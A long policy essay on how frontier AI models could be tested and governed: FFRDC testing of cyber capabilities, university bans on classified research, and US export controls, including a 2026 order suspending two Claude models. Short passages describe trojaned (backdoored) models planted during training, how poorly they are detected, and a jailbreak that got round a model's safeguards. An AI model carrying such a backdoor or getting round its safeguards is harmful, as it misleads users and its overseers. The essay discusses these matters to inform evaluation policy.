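MITRE, a nonprofit that runs the National Security Engineering Center and several other FFRDCs, has done the work closest to a government cyber evaluation. In *OCCULT*, Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models could support realistic cyberattacks. In one test, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, correctly answered more than 90 percent of multiple-choice questions about attackers' methods. In another, models directed an attack on a simulated network, and newer models from Meta and Mistral did markedly better than their predecessors. The simulation gives better evidence of danger than the questions, since a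 model can name a technique without being able to use it.

*Considerations for Evaluating Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Tasks* (2024), which researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) wrote with OpenAI staff, also argues that tests of factual knowledge can't show what a model can do in practice, and recommends realistic tasks. SEI has also tested models as defenders. In *Using ChatGPT to Analyze Your Code? Not So Fast* (2024), Mark Sherman gave ChatGPT 3.5 short programs with known security flaws, taken from SEI's coding standard. It identified fewer than half of the flaws. That model is long out of date, but the standard is public, so anyone can repeat the test on a new one.

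APL has studied "trojans", hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model during training. A trojaned image classifier might label handwritten digits correctly except when a particular mark appears in the corner. In *The TrojAI Software Framework*, Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020) released tools for making many such models, so that researchers could test detection methods on models known to be compromised. One established method flagged only about 18 percent of their trojaned digit classifiers.

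Engineers sometimes describe an autonomous system's permitted behavior in formal logic, assuming that a person can then verify that it is safe. A Lincoln Laboratory study, *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), tested this assumption by asking 62 people whether sets of such rules would keep an agent safe and let it win a simple game of capture the flag. On average, they were right 45 percent of the time. They tended to approve rules that didn't work, and those with training in formal methods were often overconfident. These results should worry agencies that rely on expert sign-off.

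RAND's researchers reached a more reassuring conclusion for the Pentagon in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022). They found that many attacks that hide an object from image-recognition software, for example with a specially designed pattern, would be impractical in the field because the attacker would need to know too much about the system, and ordinary camouflage or decoys could work better. RAND's better-known 2024 experiment on whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks came from a division outside its federally funded centers. A parent organization's reputation in AI safety therefore does not always reflect the work of its FFRDC.

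These studies show that the centers can design useful tests and publish unwelcome results, but not that any center can measure the most advanced cyber capabilities of a 2026 model within a month. Claims of that kind mostly come from the centers' leaders and supporters. In ExecutiveBiz's *Mark Peters on Realigning S&T Orgs With National Missions* (2026), MITRE's chief executive says that FFRDCs can test new capabilities under realistic conditions and supply independent evidence, but the article gives no results.

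The Pentagon says a review found that its usual measures of research organizations' performance, such as counts of activities and rates of spending, don't capture the results of a whole research portfolio. It is now piloting new measures for its laboratories, FFRDCs and UARCs, according to the announcement *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer.

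### The proposal to check the NSA's evaluations

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, proposed that FFRDCs run the classified cyber tests under Executive Order 14409. Liu is concerned that the National Security Agency (NSA) both helps write the standard and judges models against it. No outside expert can catch the agency's mistakes, which could delay a harmless model or allow a dangerous one to be released without safeguards. Developers also have less reason to volunteer for a test when they can't see the standard or tell whether the NSA applies it consistently.

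The NSA writes the standard with the Treasury and Homeland Security departments, and several other offices advise. But the NSA's director makes the final designation after consulting other officials, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*.

The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes the full proposal, which has five steps:

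1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmarks.
2. A developer volunteers a model. The Pentagon issues a task order to an FFRDC, and the developer gives the center access.
3. The center tests the model in an isolated, secure environment and keeps complete logs.
4. It sends its sponsor a classified report that says, for each standard, whether the model exceeds the threshold, falls short of it or can't be placed.
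5. The NSA's director reads the report and decides.

The proposed testers are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Pentagon rules forbid staff at federally funded research and development centers from performing inherently governmental functions, which is a good reason to leave the final decision with a government official.

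Liu models the proposal on FedRAMP, the program through which agencies approve commercial cloud services. Outside assessors test a service's security, and an official decides whether to accept the risk. The comparison supports separating tests from decisions, but it offers weaker support for the assessor's independence. Cloud companies normally choose and pay their own FedRAMP assessors, and the security requirements are public. Under the proposal, the government would pay the assessor and the benchmark would be secret, so pressure on the assessor is more likely to come from the agency than from the company.

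### Whether the centers would be independent

The Federation of American Scientists argues that FFRDCs have no stake in the result because their agreements restrict outside work and developers don't fund them. This is mostly right about money, but it depends on each agreement. The purchasing rules let a sponsor permit work for for-profit companies, and the limits on an FFRDC need not cover its parent organization. MIT, which runs Lincoln Laboratory, has had a joint AI laboratory with IBM since 2017, and IBM develops language models. SEI's joint paper with OpenAI was a sensible use of both groups' expertise, but it shows that a center can have a working relationship with a company it might later test. The Pentagon could ask each center to disclose such ties and exclude anyone who has them from the relevant test.

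Dependence on the government is harder to fix. The sponsor approves a center's work, assesses its performance every year and decides whether to renew its agreement. According to the Department of Defense, the NSA is the primary sponsor of IDA's Center for Communications and Computing, one of the four proposed testers, so that center would be checking the work of its own sponsor. The Pentagon's research office sponsors the other three, which is better, but the NSA is also part of the Pentagon. Liu presents these relationships as an advantage because the Pentagon could assign the tests under existing agreements.

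Still, a center with a five-year agreement and a large budget can survive one report that annoys its sponsor, whereas a small contractor might not. Liu concedes that the centers aren't perfectly insulated and argues only that they would be better than letting the NSA do everything. A separate team would probably catch ordinary mistakes, such as a broken test environment or a scoring error, even if it were reluctant to criticize policy.

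A larger gap in the proposal is that the centers would apply the benchmark without being asked to evaluate it. Suppose the benchmark measures how many known software flaws a model can find, but the danger is a model that can run a whole attack unaided. A center could score every model accurately and still miss the dangerous one. The task order should require the center to report any faults it finds in the benchmark along with the model's results.

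Two centers with different sponsors could also test some of the same models without seeing each other's results. Disagreements would reveal unclear rules or careless testing. If both centers sent their reports to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, the NSA couldn't quietly ignore a criticism.

Another option is a new center with a different sponsor. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes an FFRDC under the Commerce Department, whose work would include identifying AI security risks. The center wouldn't depend on the Pentagon for its budget, but it would need time to build secure facilities and hire cleared staff, which existing centers have.

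### Cost, speed and publication

Liu estimates that the testing program would cost $30 million to $75 million in its first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. It would need 38 to 58 staff-years annually, including 20 to 30 to run 15 to 30 evaluations. Liu acknowledges that these are rough guesses, because the Pentagon doesn't publish how much staff time each center gets. If the low cost is paired with the low number of evaluations and the high cost with the high number, each evaluation would cost about $1.3 million to $1.7 million after the first year.

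The staff would take up less than 1 percent of the 6,053 staff-years Congress allows. But sponsors already ask for far more than that limit, so AI testing would displace other work unless Congress raised the limit. Critics can also cite the Government Accountability Office's concerns about weak oversight, noncompetitive contracts and centers that drift beyond their missions. Liu replies that these are problems of cost and management and don't make the technical work worse. That is reasonable for a single test, but poor oversight could let bad work go unnoticed for years.

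Time may limit testing more than money does. The executive order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before its release to selected partners. Liu's figures imply 12 to 16 staff-months of testing per model, so finishing within a month would take 12 to 16 people. A team of 20 to 30 could handle only one or two models at a time. If three companies submitted models in the same month, at least one would have to wait or get a shorter test. The Pentagon could save some days by signing a standing task order in advance, letting a center start as soon as a model arrived.

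Liu doubts that the Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, could work faster, because its budget and staff are small. She also thinks the order was written to keep authority with national security agencies. Congress could solve the budget and staffing problem by giving CAISI more money, including money it would otherwise spend on the centers.

The proposal would do little for publication, because the centers' reports would be classified and Liu doesn't call for public summaries. Under her other, more open recommendation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria, at a one-time cost of about $2.5 million, for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models. Companies would learn from the criteria how to qualify for access, but not how well anyone had tested the models.

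The centers could publish more without revealing the benchmark. MITRE's public study shows that a center can describe its general methods and report results on unclassified tests. An annual report could also state how many models each center tested, how many tests finished within 30 days, and how often the NSA's director departed from a center's findings.

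## What university bans on classified research change

MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory, one of the four proposed testers for the NSA's classified benchmark, but doesn't allow classified research on campus. Harvard and Stanford have similar bans. These bans affect which publicly funded AI safety projects a professor can accept, who can join them, and which have to go elsewhere.

### Why universities object to secret research

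Universities judge people by work that others can read. Students earn doctorates with theses, departments promote professors for published research, and skeptics challenge results in seminars. If a student wrote a classified thesis on how much a chatbot helps with weapon design, only examiners with clearances could assess it, she couldn't show it to most employers, and few later students could build on it.

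Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969, last revised in 2016) bars the university from awarding a degree for a secret thesis. The university must also ignore scholarly work in appointments and promotions unless the whole advisory board can inspect it. Stanford's professors first adopted these rules in 1967, before the largest campus protests over military research.

*In the Public Interest* (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, 2002) explains MIT's position in more detail. It is the report of a faculty committee chaired by Sheila Widnall, a former secretary of the Air Force. The committee expected classified work on campus to create two classes of people, because foreign students and other uncleared colleagues couldn't enter some laboratories. Department heads would need clearances to judge their own staff. The government might classify a student's thesis halfway through if professors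 in the same area did secret work. Even an unclassified paper might need a security review if one of its authors also worked on a classified project.

### How MIT and Stanford gave up laboratories

Both universities had done a lot of military research. During the Second World War, MIT's Radiation Laboratory developed radar in secret with a staff of nearly 4,000. In the early 1950s, MIT moved classified electronics research from the campus to Lincoln Laboratory. MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, founded by the engineer Charles Stark Draper, designed guidance systems for Polaris missiles and the Apollo moon missions.

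On March 4, 1969, during the Vietnam War, MIT professors and students organized a research stoppage to protest the emphasis on military technology. A review panel recommended that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Instrumentation Laboratory take on more civilian projects, reduce secrecy and work more closely with the campus. Protests continued, and the executive committee of MIT's governing board barred new work on weapons systems meant for operational use. In May 1970, MIT's president announced that the university could keep the Lincoln Laboratory but couldn't run the Instrumentation Laboratory under that limit. The Instrumentation Laboratory, renamed the Draper Laboratory, became independent in 1973. Chan and colleagues describe the financial consequences for MIT as severe.

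In April 1969, students occupied Stanford's Applied Electronics Laboratory, which did classified research on campus. The faculty senate passed its openness resolution on April 24. Many protesters also wanted the university to take closer control of the Stanford Research Institute, a contract research organization it owned, and end the institute's military work. The trustees instead chose to separate from the institute, which became independent in 1970.

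The separations ended the universities' involvement in the work, but the work continued. Once independent, Draper no longer had to follow MIT's limit on weapons projects. Protesters had wanted Stanford to use its control over the institute, but Stanford lost that control when the two separated.

### What the policies prohibit

Harvard University's *Openness in Research* (2014) and the Stanford and MIT rules agree on most points.

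| | Harvard | MIT | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified work on campus | Barred, with rare exceptions | Barred, with rare exceptions | Barred; limited access to secret data that is peripheral to a project |
| Sponsor's veto over publication | Barred | Barred, with rare exceptions | Barred |
| Usual limit on a sponsor's delay | 30 days | 90 days, plus 30 if MIT agrees | 90 days |
| Nationality limits | Generally barred; exceptions need two approvals | Generally barred, with rare exceptions | Barred if they put foreign members at an intellectual disadvantage |
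| Theses | No student involvement in projects whose restrictions may delay a degree | Only findings that can be public; publication can wait 90 days | No secret theses |
| Exempt off-campus unit | None named | Lincoln Laboratory | None named |

MIT's limits on sponsors' delays come from the company guidelines that Chan's committee summarized in 2002. The wording on nationality is current and comes from MIT's *Working with International Staff and Students*, which states that campus research doesn't restrict foreign participation. MIT's *Export Compliance Management Plan* covers the main campus and several smaller sites but not Lincoln.

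Universities differ more in the exceptions they allow than in the bans themselves. MIT requires that a restricted project be crucially important to its educational mission and demonstrably necessary for the national good, and it approved none between 1975 and 2002. Harvard lets a researcher or school decide whether to accept a federal award whose legal terms restrict publication or participants' citizenship, though a dean and the vice provost for research must approve citizenship limits. Harvard sets no cap on restricted research but expects it to remain a small fraction of the university's work.

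Other universities have looser rules or leave more to administrators. The University of Louisville's *Classified or Sensitive Research* generally rules out such contracts but allows case-by-case exceptions, and at Brown University the research vice-president's office reviews any citizenship limits. Arizona State University allows classified research but regulates it to keep secrecy away from teaching and open research. The University of New Hampshire's *Classified Work* lets researchers use classified information off campus but requires any related work on campus to stay open.

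### Three AI safety projects

Suppose a professor wants to run three projects. In the first, her team would compare a chatbot's answers about bomb design with classified designs. The second is an unclassified study of whether models hide their reasoning, but the sponsor wants 60 days to review the paper before publication. In the third, her team would examine an unreleased model's weights under a confidentiality agreement.

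| Project | Harvard | MIT campus | Stanford | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified nuclear evaluation | Fails | Fails | Fails | A national laboratory |
| Study with a 60-day delay | Fails unless the sponsor accepts 30 days | Passes | Passes | Usually unnecessary |
| Unreleased model weights | Possible | Fails if students need the weights | Doubtful | The developer or an outside testing organization |

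The nuclear evaluation has almost no chance of an exception. Stanford allows some researchers to use information under national security controls, but only if colleagues without access can still take part in every intellectually significant part of the project. They couldn't here, because secret weapon designs are central to the evaluation. At MIT, the professor would have to show that the country needed the work done on campus, which is hard when Los Alamos has the designs, the approved machines and the cleared staff. She could join the test at Los Alamos if she had the right clearance. Her students could write testing software on campus for harmless questions, as long as that work was worth publishing without the secret results.

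The second project depends on the details of the contract. A 60-day delay gives the sponsor time to review a paper, but a right to delay publication until the sponsor is satisfied is a veto, which all three universities would refuse. The project could also lose its exclusion from export controls if it accepted a veto. Under Harvard University's rules, sponsors can comment on a paper but can't demand changes on their own authority. Stanford and Harvard also require a company that claims a paper reveals its secrets to identify the sentences it objects to. This makes it harder for a developer to use confidentiality as an excuse to block an embarrassing result.

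AI safety researchers may themselves want to delay publication for a staged release, and 60 or 90 days would often give a developer enough time to fix a weakness. When a fix takes longer, Stanford's vice provost and dean of research can approve a longer delay if it is in the best interests of the research and the contract guarantees eventual publication. Stanford still forbids involving students in such a project if the longer delay could hold up their theses.

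The project on model weights is the hardest to place, even though none of it is classified. MIT's 2002 guidelines ruled out research that requires students to have access to a company's confidential information, and barred MIT from letting students sign nondisclosure agreements as part of a research program. A professor could still study the weights with other staff, but she couldn't build a normal doctoral project around them.

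Stanford University treats a project as secret if it relies on confidential data so central that a group member without access couldn't take part fully. Model weights would seem to meet that test in a study of the model itself. The policy also lets researchers keep an outside company's information confidential, so the professor could argue that the project is acceptable if everyone in the group can use the weights and the team can publish its findings. She would have a weak case if the agreement excluded foreign students, because Stanford refuses controlled information that would disadvantage them, according to its *Export Controls and Stanford's Openness in Research Policy*. Harvard is more permissive, provided that the confidentiality terms are in the grant agreement from the start and her students' degrees aren't at risk.

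If the weights are export-controlled, MIT adds another step. Its *Request for Export-Control Exception to Open Research Policy* (2025) asks for the name of everyone with access, the building and room, and whether the research could be done without the controlled item. It also warns that attackers frequently target the campus network. A developer might reasonably refuse to send its most valuable file there, whatever the university's policy on openness.

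The professor could instead study a model with public weights, which would keep her students involved but might not answer questions about the newest systems. The developer could also run her experiments on its own machines and give her results she can publish, or she could work there during a sabbatical. Students can take summer jobs at the developer, but under MIT's rules they couldn't include confidential findings in a thesis.

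### Withholding results by choice

These policies mainly limit what a sponsor can require, so researchers can usually still choose to withhold dangerous prompts. Stanford's definition of secrecy covers publication restrictions that an outside sponsor imposes. Arizona State explicitly permits self-imposed restrictions based on professional ethics.

If a funder writes into the award that only vetted people may access hazardous transcripts, the university might therefore see this safety measure as a restriction on publication and object. The researchers could instead propose the restricted release in their own data plan, with the university's agreement, while the award guarantees their right to publish the findings.

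Chan and colleagues would have objected even to some voluntary withholding. They argued that results published without the methods behind them aren't science, because nobody can replicate or refute them. Giving vetted outsiders access to the methods partly meets this objection, but keeping them secret from everyone except the authors does not.

### What the bans protect and what they displace

The clearest benefit of a ban is that students and foreign colleagues can take part in nearly everything that happens on campus. People on temporary visas earn about 60 percent of US computer science doctorates, so about six students in a typical group of ten doctoral students couldn't get an ordinary clearance. If the group's main project were classified, those six would need different work and the other four might struggle to publish a thesis.

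The bans can't guarantee openness, because they apply only to agreements the university signs. Restricted Data stays secret even on campus. Chan's committee also knew of unclassified projects whose results the government later classified, sometimes taking them out of the professor's control. At Louisville, a change from sensitive to classified status is a reason to terminate the contract, which keeps classified work off campus but may end the project.

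How much research a ban excludes also depends on how readily the government classifies it. The Harvard Crimson's *Research Battle Leads to Policy Flip* (1985) described an order that made classification easier by requiring officials to show only that openness could reasonably be expected to cause damage, not that it would cause "identifiable damage". The newspaper pointed out that the more contract research the government classified, the less Harvard could do. Universities with bans could lose AI research in the same way if officials began classifying cyber evaluations that university teams now run openly.

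Work that moves off campus usually gets less academic scrutiny. The Pentagon's rule that it must approve its centers' publications can also affect research on campus. The MIT committee warned in 2002 that a professor who collaborated with Lincoln Laboratory staff could face a Pentagon review of her own papers, even if Lincoln hadn't paid for her work. A joint project on detecting deceptive models could therefore subject campus researchers to the kind of publication review that MIT had kept off campus. The committee suggested a separate fund for fundamental research without those terms.

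Company work can be even harder to inspect, because a developer has no duty to publish and can end an outsider's access. If universities turn down confidential projects on unreleased models, more of the research on those models will be done by the developers' own employees. Losing this outside research could harm AI safety more than losing classified research on campus, since national laboratories and federally funded centers already host classified work.

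### The case for relaxing the bans

Chan's committee set out several arguments for classified research on campus before rejecting it. Professors could apply specialized knowledge to urgent national problems, offer technical judgments independent of Lincoln's staff, and be ready to help in an emergency. These arguments have some force in AI, where government teams have trouble recruiting experts on language models. A professor who won't leave her university might agree to spend one day a week in a secure room near her office.

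The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, makes a more political argument, accusing Stanford of a double standard for refusing classified defense work while obscuring the sources of some foreign funding. It says classified projects could lead to new defense companies, but concedes that they could also make Stanford a larger target. The complaint about foreign money is a good reason to disclose the donors, but it doesn't show that secret research belongs on campus.

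Defenders of the bans can reply that professors can do classified work without a classified laboratory on campus. The MIT committee estimated that as many as 75 MIT professors already held clearances, mostly through outside organizations, and recommended that MIT hold clearances for those who needed them. It wanted them to read classified material at Lincoln or at Draper, which is close to campus. It also thought they should review secret programs, warning that such programs can get worse without qualified outside critics. In AI, a cleared professor could check whether a secret benchmark measures anything useful while her students continued doing open research.

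The committee would also have let the government use specialized campus facilities in an emergency, with restricted access and a fixed end date. After a serious AI-enabled cyberattack, for example, a university team might help analyze an unfamiliar model for a few weeks. The end date would keep that help from becoming a permanent secret program.

The case for loosening the rules on companies' confidential information is stronger. A university could let students study unreleased models if the developer guaranteed their right to publish within 90 days, gave every member of the group equal access, and could remove only specific confidential details. The students would give up some freedom to discuss the model during the project but would keep their theses.

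Neither side has shown how much AI safety research the bans prevent or displace. Chan and colleagues relied on MIT's history and on interviews rather than a comparison of research output. MIT approved no exceptions for 27 years, but this doesn't show how much research its ban prevented, because professors who expected a refusal may not have asked. Universities could record each AI project they turn down, the condition that caused the refusal, and whether the work continued elsewhere. Comparing those records with projects at universities such as Arizona State, which permits classified research under its own rules, would give a rough idea of how much work the bans stop and how much they move elsewhere.

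## How far export controls reach into AI safety collaboration

A university that refuses classified contracts is still subject to export law, which applies regardless of who funds a project. The main US export rules for AI are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. They cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information someone needs to develop, make or use a product. They can apply when a developer sends a file to London or when a professor in Boston shows the same file to a foreign student.

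### The questions an exporter has to answer

Whether a safety researcher needs a license depends on five questions:

1. Do the regulations cover what she wants to share? They cover a file of model weights, but BIS has long advised that they don't cover the service of providing computing power.
2. Is it published, or did it come out of fundamental research? If so, the regulations generally don't apply.
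3. Does the other person receive it? The regulations call this a "release", and a mere chance to open a file isn't enough.
4. Which country does the release count as an export to?
5. Does that combination of item, country, person and purpose require a license?

Releasing controlled technology or source code to someone abroad normally counts as an export to the country where they are. Releasing it to a foreign person in the United States is a deemed export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A student who was born in Shanghai and later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

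To find out whether an export needs a license, an exporter looks the item up on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and shows which destinations need a license. Items without a specific entry need a license mainly for embargoed countries, restricted organizations and prohibited uses such as weapons programs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also require a license for a particular export by sending the company an "is informed" letter, which can be confidential and takes effect without any change to the list.

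Publishing research is the simplest way to free it from export controls. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* lists the usual routes, including libraries, open conferences and public websites, as long as readers are free to pass the material on. A team that posts its test code online can share it with colleagues in any country.

### How a publication veto removes the research exclusion

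Unpublished work can also be exempt. The fundamental research exclusion, which follows NSDD-189, covers technology and software that arise from research the team intends to publish. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tells its researchers that the exclusion does not apply if they have agreed to let a sponsor approve publication or have accepted citizenship limits on the team.

Under University of California guidance, a sponsor can still review a draft before publication for confidential information it supplied, as long as the review causes only a temporary delay. If the sponsor will also consider whether to withhold the results, the work no longer counts as fundamental research.

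Suppose an AI developer pays a university team to study whether its models hide their reasoning. The contract might give the developer 60 days to point out its own trade secrets in a draft, or it might let the developer refuse publication. The experiments would be the same, but a right to refuse publication can make the team's unpublished code and findings subject to export regulations. The university then has to check them against the control list before a student from China joins the project. It would probably find that most of the code needs no license, since few entries describe ordinary machine-learning research, but it is liable if it is wrong.

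The exclusion covers the results of fundamental research. BIS says it doesn't apply to technology or software that someone releases to a team for use in that research. A developer's secret weights therefore stay subject to the regulations even in a laboratory that publishes all its findings.

The same section can burden researchers who choose to withhold hazardous results. If a researcher, institution or company decides to restrict access to technology or software from its results, that material becomes subject to the regulations where it falls within their scope. Suppose a team writes a program that automatically finds ways past chatbots' safeguards. The team has to consider export law for each recipient if it gives the program to five vetted experts abroad, but the regulations generally don't apply if it posts the program on a public website, where attackers can also download it. Many prompts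 and transcripts may not be "technology" in the legal sense, and transfers to allied countries would rarely need a license, but the law still makes sharing with a few vetted experts more work than publishing openly.

A veto over publication matters most in the months before a paper is published, when colleagues are exchanging drafts and code. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) includes an official answer about a paper written under a Department of Energy grant that required clearance before publication. Under that answer, the export regulations didn't cover the paper, although an author who published without clearance could face penalties under other laws.

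### The control on model weights

For about 22 months the control list had an entry specifically for AI models, ECCN 4E091. BIS added it through the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before the Biden administration ended. The entry covered model weights that developers kept private, if training had used at least 10^26 computing operations. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill on AI evaluation uses the same threshold. Reaching it would take roughly a month with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips that each manage 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

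Models with openly released weights were exempt. Requiring a license for a file that anyone could already download would have achieved little, and the regulations generally don't cover published software.

Under the rule, a developer needed authorization to send controlled weights abroad, for example to a foreign institute that wanted to test the model on its own machines. The entry didn't apply to evaluators who only typed questions into the model, because they received no weights.

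Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but on May 13 Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Akin headlined its summary *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, and many later accounts also treat the rule as rescinded from that day. Commerce's own announcement was ambiguous, because the web page said that the department had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF version said that it had "initiated" one.

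Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office to look into it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of May 12, found that the rule remained legally in effect because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal it. GAO is not a court, but Commerce had conceded the main point by telling GAO that it had only begun the repeal process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. In an earlier attempt to complete the repeal, BIS sent a rule to White House reviewers in February and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

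GAO also concluded that the blanket policy of not enforcing was a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. Warren had GAO's decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on May 18. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* explains that Congress treats such printing as a substitute for the missing submission. Members could then use a fast-track procedure to try to overturn the policy.

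BIS repealed the model-weight control with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the new rule formally rescinds the 2025 rule and removes ECCN 4E091. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the new rule removes "most of" the 2025 rule, but the surviving parts it describes concern chips. The control was therefore law from January 13, 2025 to November 19, 2026, though Commerce refused to enforce it for most of that time.

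Developers who sent controlled weights abroad without a license in those months may still face a theoretical legal risk. After the GAO decision, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) had warned exporters that the government has five years to bring a case. The administration that disowned the rule is unlikely to bring one, but a later administration might.

The November rule regulates access to computing power. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows the center provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau and other places under US arms embargoes. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100 chips would exceed the limit. The limit applies to the center's total for all such companies. A Chinese developer that wanted to test a published safety method on a few rented chips in Malaysia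 might therefore find that the center had no room left under the limit. The same developer could rent chips in the United States without triggering this rule, because chips installed there haven't been exported.

Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license too, except those going to certain recipients with US ties. A safety laboratory at a Singapore university might have to wait for a license before buying its own server.

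### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order

In a letter Anthropic received on June 12, 2026, Commerce restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without relying on the model-weight entry. The two share one underlying model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable was on general sale with safeguards, while Mythos had some safeguards lifted and went to a smaller group of users. The law firm describes the letter as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

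Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says that the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic still switched both models off for everyone, saying it had to in order to be sure of complying. Checking the nationality of hundreds of millions of users would have been very hard, and many businesses had built the models into software that passes on requests from foreign staff.

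Anthropic said the letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, this found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak. It also said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and that nobody had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks.

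Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small. An independent laboratory could check the company's main claim by giving Fable and GPT-5.5 the same code and comparing what they found. If the results were similar, blocking Fable alone would have done little to hinder attackers.

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter and finds that its reach doesn't match its legal basis. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but restricted people from every foreign country. It didn't say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The regulations' definition of a foreign national excludes lawful permanent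 residents, so the order would have let a British engineer with a green card keep access but not a colleague on a temporary visa.

According to the essay, Commerce was unlikely to have used the control list instead, because the administration had already rescinded the entry for model weights. But GAO's decision a month earlier shows that the entry was still law. Still, using the entry would have been embarrassing, since Commerce had told its staff to ignore it, and would not have stopped anyone from asking Fable questions.

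On June 26 the government gave partial permission for access to resume, and on June 30 the restrictions ended, 18 days after they began.

### Whether using a model releases its technology

A chatbot user sends text to the company's servers and gets text back, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review argues that such a user doesn't receive anything that BIS has normally treated as a release. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that potential access to technology isn't a release because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

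The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival company sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival gets part of what makes the original model valuable without copying its weights. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of extracting its models' capabilities this way.

The essay responds by comparing chatbot answers to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. Someone with enough patience can work backward from object code to something like the source code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The essay argues that the chance of distillation likewise shouldn't make a chatbot's answer a release.

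This is a good argument about what the regulations say, but it doesn't show that distillation is harmless. To prevent distillation, a company can look for accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions. That would target distillation better than a ban by nationality, which blocks a Danish schoolteacher but misses a foreign laboratory using American accounts. Distillation also had little to do with what Anthropic thought worried officials, since a jailbreak helps someone misuse a model without giving them a copy of it.

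Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that a single answer from a model could count as technology if it contained information necessary to develop an item the regulations control. This theory fits misuse better, and it avoids the dispute about release because the user plainly receives the answer. But the June letter restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled items that their answers would help to develop.

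The government's position was stronger for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Some staff work directly with model weights, and giving a foreign colleague access to the weights is probably a release. An order limited to these employees would have had a stronger legal basis and would not have required a public shutdown.

Sanctions law might also provide a basis for restricting access. Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute that authorizes them bars the president from blocking "informational materials", a term that may include a chatbot's answers. Legion Legaltech raised this point when it sued the government in a Washington federal court on June 23. The company also argued that neither the export statute nor the regulation supports treating use of a model as a release.

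The restrictions ended a week later, which made a ruling on those arguments unlikely. Federal courts normally dismiss a challenge to an order that is no longer in effect, unless the plaintiff can show that the dispute is likely to recur or still needs a remedy. A developer that receives a similar letter may therefore have to litigate the same question from the beginning while its product is off the market.

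BIS has taken a broader view of its powers over remote use. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the November rule departs from the bureau's advice that providing computing power isn't subject to the regulations. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but the bill has not become law. That history suggests the bureau doubted its existing authority, and companies could use those doubts against it in court.

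### Three collaborations

Suppose a doctoral student from India, on a temporary visa at a US university, studies how to detect deception in language models. She starts with a model whose weights are public and later gets a copy of an unreleased one from its developer. A British evaluator in London tests the unreleased model over the internet while it runs on the developer's American servers. The table shows how the rules would probably apply in December 2026.

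| | Student, open weights | Student, unreleased weights | UK evaluator, remote use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the weights subject to the EAR? | No, if published | Yes | Yes, but she doesn't get them |
| Is there a release? | Doesn't matter | Yes, to her | Probably not |
| Which country counts? | None | India | Britain, if there is a release |
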